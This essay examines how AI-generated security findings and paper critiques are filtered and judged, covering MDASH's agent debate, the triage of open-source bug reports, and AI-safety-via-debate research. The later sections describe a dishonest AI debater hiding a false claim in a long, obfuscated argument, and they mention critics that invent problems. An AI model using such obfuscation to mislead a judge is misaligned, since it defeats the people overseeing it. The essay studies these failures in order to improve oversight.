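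Machines can run a reproducer, but much of the judging remains. Stenberg writes that curl's maintainers worked "fiercely" for days to reach their first verdicts on the November OSS Scanner findings, even though every finding came with a reproducer.

Valsorda suggests including AI analysis in a project's automated checks. The person who had just written the code could then judge many of the claims without relearning how it was supposed to behave. Microsoft already does something similar with MDASH, its vulnerability-finding system, which can show its results as alerts beside a proposed change.

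### How MDASH sorts its own findings

MDASH runs more than 100 specialised AI agents on several different models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages, most of which discard or test claims before a person sees them.

The system first indexes the code and works out where an attacker could feed in data. In the scanning stage, auditing agents each look for one narrow kind of flaw and record a hypothesis with their evidence. A general model without these instructions runs alongside them and catches more than half of the bugs, mostly shallow ones, according to Microsoft's *From research to reality*, an interview with Taesoo Kim, the company's vice-president of security research. The models are meant to find as many vulnerabilities as possible at this stage, so later stages have to filter out the false positives.

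In the validation stage, other agents debate each finding. One plays the software's developer and might argue that the behaviour is documented or that the auditor used the program wrongly. Another plays an attacker and argues that the fault has security consequences. If the agents disagree, the majority decides, and the system can mark the finding as less certain so that later stages examine it more closely. Taesoo Kim's team modelled the developer agent on the replies researchers often get to real bug reports. Such an agent might have helped with the Mythos scan of curl, where three of the five supposed vulnerabilities were shortcomings the documentation already described.

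MDASH then merges duplicates, such as several findings that one patch would fix. In the last stage, it tries to prove each remaining finding by building an input that triggers the fault, such as a document that crashes a PDF viewer. The crash shows that an input can reach the faulty code and meet the conditions for failure. It doesn't show whether an attacker could take control of the program, which matters more for the severity rating. Taesoo Kim says that automating this assessment is still future work.

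Microsoft tested the system on a private sample driver, an interview exercise with 21 planted vulnerabilities. In that run, the system found all 21 with no false positives. It also found 96% of 28 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had confirmed in one Windows component over five years, and all seven in another. The tests on old vulnerabilities measure only recall. The driver result is encouraging, but false alarms are a bigger problem in mature code, where real flaws are rarer than in the driver.

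The clearest evidence about what the filter loses comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the system receives the source code and a description, and must produce an input that crashes the program. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that an improved version of MDASH succeeded on 96.5% of them and traces the 52 failures to three stages.

| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
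|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 8 | Agents didn't identify the intended flaw |
| Validation | 10 | Agents rejected a true finding as a false positive |
| Proof | 34 | Agents couldn't build a working demonstration |

The validation agents rejected the right finding in fewer than 1% of cases. The true rate may be higher, because the 96.5% also includes crashes caused by flaws other than the intended one. The agents also had a description of a flaw they knew was there, which they wouldn't have for unfamiliar code. Because every case contains a real vulnerability, the benchmark doesn't measure how many false claims the debate lets through.

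The proof stage had more than three times as many failures as validation. Some programs accepted only complicated inputs, such as fonts or video files, and others took too long to build. A bounty programme that requires a reproducer would reject true findings for the same reasons.

One rejected finding was that a program used memory after releasing it. The auditor was right about the flaw but wrote only that there was a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released the memory. The validation agents found no such code and dismissed the claim. GPT-5.5 later named the line that started the release, which gave the agents something definite to check. So this filter can discard a true claim because it is worded vaguely. With newer models, MDASH solved 19 to 23 of the 52 failed cases.

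### Ninety-nine reports for six projects

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of unchecked AI findings to 99 private reports, which they sent to six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese account, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), the projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out a fix for each before anyone contacted the maintainers.

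The manual checks took about two days per project. If one person spent two working days on each, the researchers spent 96 hours in all, or about an hour per report. If all seven worked both days, they spent 672 hours, or nearly seven per report. There were at least 2,000 raw findings, so even 672 hours would have allowed only 20 minutes for each. Software and the removal of duplicates therefore probably eliminated most of them.

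An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, the six teams would have needed at least 1,000 hours to read the 2,000 raw findings, but only 50 to 100 hours to read the 99 reports. If the maintainers would otherwise have read everything, the pilot probably saved far more time than the researchers spent, but the maintainers would more likely have stopped reading.

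By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. If every fix corrected a real fault, at least 56% of the reports were valid. The totals don't show whether the maintainers had rejected any of the other 44 or just hadn't fixed them yet. They also don't show how many of the thousands of unreported findings were real flaws.

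The companies have a commercial interest in the result. Microsoft announced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, at the same time, and had been inviting customers to sign up for a preview of MDASH. The six projects came from a group that GitHub already funds, so their maintainers may have been unusually willing to cooperate.

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do similar checks on a much larger scale. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. But the firms count a bug as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside what the project promises to protect against. The curl maintainers do take those limits into account, and they accepted only 11% of the OSS Scanner findings as vulnerabilities, although 91% were real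 faults. An outside firm can establish that a fault exists, but it usually knows less than the maintainers about what they will regard as a vulnerability.

Checking claims centrally also moves the backlog to reporting and fixing. Anthropic says human triage limits how fast it discloses findings, and it had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 that the firms confirmed. Some of the rest were duplicates, but many were real bugs that nobody had the capacity to report. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the independent check. Of all 5,087 findings that maintainers received, 629 had a patch. A Netty maintainer in the Microsoft pilot likewise said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

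### What a filter throws away

Suppose a filter has the same error rates as the fallible adjudicator in the earlier example, so it keeps 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 of them valid, it passes on 140, including 45 valid ones. At curl's lower estimate of 1.75 person-hours per verdict, the adjudicator spends 245 person-hours instead of 1,750. The filter saves 1,505 person-hours but loses five flaws, so it is worth using if catching each of those flaws is worth less than about 300 person-hours, ignoring the resources needed to run the filter.

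This calculation assumes that the filter rejects every kind of false claim at the same rate. But if the filter and the critic use similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose 400 of the 950 false claims rest on a mistake the filter also makes, such as overlooking a documented exception, and the filter passes 90% of those and 10% of the other 550. It then passes 415 false claims instead of 95.

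| | No filter | Filter with separate mistakes | Filter that shares the critic's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to judge | 1,000 | 140 | 460 |
| Valid claims among them | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 5% | 32% | 10% |
| Person-hours | 1,750 | 245 | 805 |
| Person-hours per valid claim | 35 | 5.4 | 17.9 |

The second filter might have looked as good as the first in a test on another critic's claims. Developers therefore need to test a filter on claims from the critic it will work with. MDASH uses models from more than one source partly so that one model's output can contradict another's, but different models can still make the same mistake. People can too, and the contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments apparently missed some of its invented problems.

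Adjudicators can complain about the false claims that get through the filter, but nobody sees the valid ones it discards. A team that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too strict. The remedy is to judge a random sample of the discarded claims, though this takes a lot of work when few of them are valid. In the example, the filter discards 860 claims, five of them valid. A sample of 100 would take 175 person-hours to judge and have only a 46% chance of containing any of the five, so finding none would be weak evidence that the filter was safe.

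A team can test the filter with less work by feeding it claims that experts have already confirmed. If it discards ten out of 100, the team can estimate a loss rate of 10% without judging any new claims. The CyberGym failures are useful for the same reason. However, old confirmed claims may be easier to recognise than new ones, especially if the training data for the filter's model covered them. A team could combine the two methods by sampling more heavily from the discarded claims that the filter classified with the least confidence.

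### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Structured debate could reduce the work of judging each claim, whereas a filter reduces the number of claims that people judge. In MDASH, the agents vote on a finding, but *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a human judge. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

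In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first system argues that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may now need to check only how long a passport takes, rather than compare the two holidays.

The same narrowing could work on a long technical argument. Suppose a critic presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, and an opponent says the result is wrong. The critic states the intermediate result after step 500. If the opponent disputes it, the error must be in the first half; otherwise, it must be in the second. Each exchange halves the disputed part, so after ten exchanges a single step remains. If a step takes five minutes to check, the judge spends five minutes plus the time needed to follow the debate, instead of 83 hours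 checking the whole calculation.

For the WebSocket report sent to curl, a system defending the code could have pointed to the tests around the `strcpy` call. The critic would then have had to name an input that got past those tests, and a maintainer could have checked that one input. Stenberg asked hackers_ for much the same thing and got invented details in reply. In a debate, the opposing system would have the job of exposing such inventions.

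Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, by reading one side's argument. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

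Even a perfect debate wouldn't reduce the number of claims. But if it cut the time per verdict from 1.75 person-hours to 0.25 (an invented figure), judging all 1,000 claims in the earlier example would take 250 person-hours. Judging only the 140 claims that the good filter passes on would take about as long at 1.75 person-hours each, but with debate a person would see all 50 valid claims.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

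This narrowing works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano describe how the narrowing failed in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many plausible steps. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step, and the dishonest debater might not know which it was either.

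Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Computers can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows the argument is wrong, but no known method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time. An opponent who has to challenge one range can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

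The judge can't fix this with a simple rule. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has identified a flaw, dishonest debaters will win with long, tangled arguments. If the judge rejects long arguments whenever the opponent insists that they contain a flaw somewhere, correct long arguments will fail too. Adjudicators would face this problem if a critic supported a false claim with hundreds of steps about how different parts of a program interact. A maintainer might be nearly sure that the program is safe and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument.

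Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras solved part of the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The original theory let the honest debater do an astronomical amount of computation. The new protocols apply when people could in principle answer the question by following a step-by-step procedure that consults human judgement along the way, and when the honest AI system can carry out that procedure. One debater sets out the steps and the other points to a wrong one. An honest debater can always find a wrong step by running the procedure and comparing the results.

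They proved that the honest debater then has to do only somewhat more work than the procedure takes, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however long the procedure is. If they vary from one occasion to the next, the number depends on how strongly small changes in them affect the answer. The result doesn't help, though, when the honest debater knows an answer is wrong but has no manageable procedure for showing why, as in the primes example.

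The same three researchers addressed that case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then argues that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

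Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any is wrong. The estimator suspects an error but can't locate it, so it gives every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.004%, and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The prover can object to any single estimate, but it gains little by showing that one step's chance should be 100% instead of 99%.

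The same tactic would defeat a correct argument with 1,000 essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest debater has a stable argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument based on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable if it needs only most of them to hold, but a long argument in which every step must hold usually isn't. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

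Many claims about code may not meet the condition. A proof that no input can overflow a buffer may depend on a hundred checks, and the program is unsafe if any one of them is missing. A claim that an attack works can also depend on a chain of conditions, though a critic can demonstrate the attack more directly with a reproducer. Both papers prove what ideal debaters could achieve and don't test whether trained models would behave that way. A debate over whether a flaw matters would still end with a question about how people use the software, and the judge would have to know enough to answer it.

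### A simulated author

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) tests a less formal kind of argument on scientific papers. In its system, reviewer agents criticise a paper and an author agent answers them. The system first draws up questions suited to the paper, such as whether its improvements are statistically significant, and assigns a reviewer agent to each question. The reviewer agents must name the part of the paper that each criticism concerns.

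The author agent then reads the whole paper and rates how justified each criticism is and how strong the evidence for it is. The two agents can argue for up to three rounds. The system discards criticisms with a combined score below 0.4 and ranks the rest by severity. For a paper on language models for antibodies, this reduced 36 criticisms to 14. One of the discarded criticisms was that the paper hadn't tried other training objectives, but the paper had justified its choice and tested it.

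On average, the system kept about 40% of the criticisms. Zou and colleagues tested the system on 100 papers for which area chairs had marked the statements in human reviews as valid or invalid. Compared with the valid statements, the system's output had an F1 score of 50.2 with the author agent and 45.2 without it. Removing either of the system's other two main parts lowered the score by less.

That is a real but modest gain for a step that discards three criticisms in five. The published comparison doesn't separate precision from recall, so it can't show how many valid criticisms the author agent removed. The score also counts a correct criticism as an error if no human reviewer made it. To allow for this, three senior doctoral students judged 50 criticisms that had matched the human reviews poorly, drawn from five systems. They considered 88.9% of the criticisms valid for both DIAGPaper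 and Reviewer2, an older system with a single reviewer and no simulated author. With about ten criticisms per system, the test could only have detected a large difference.

Most of DIAGPaper's errors in that test (71%) were plausible but excessive demands, such as for large extra experiments outside the paper's scope. A simulated author that checks criticisms against the text is unlikely to catch these, because the paper does lack the experiments. The agents may also share mistakes, since one underlying model plays both reviewer and author. The models used, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones might argue better in both roles.
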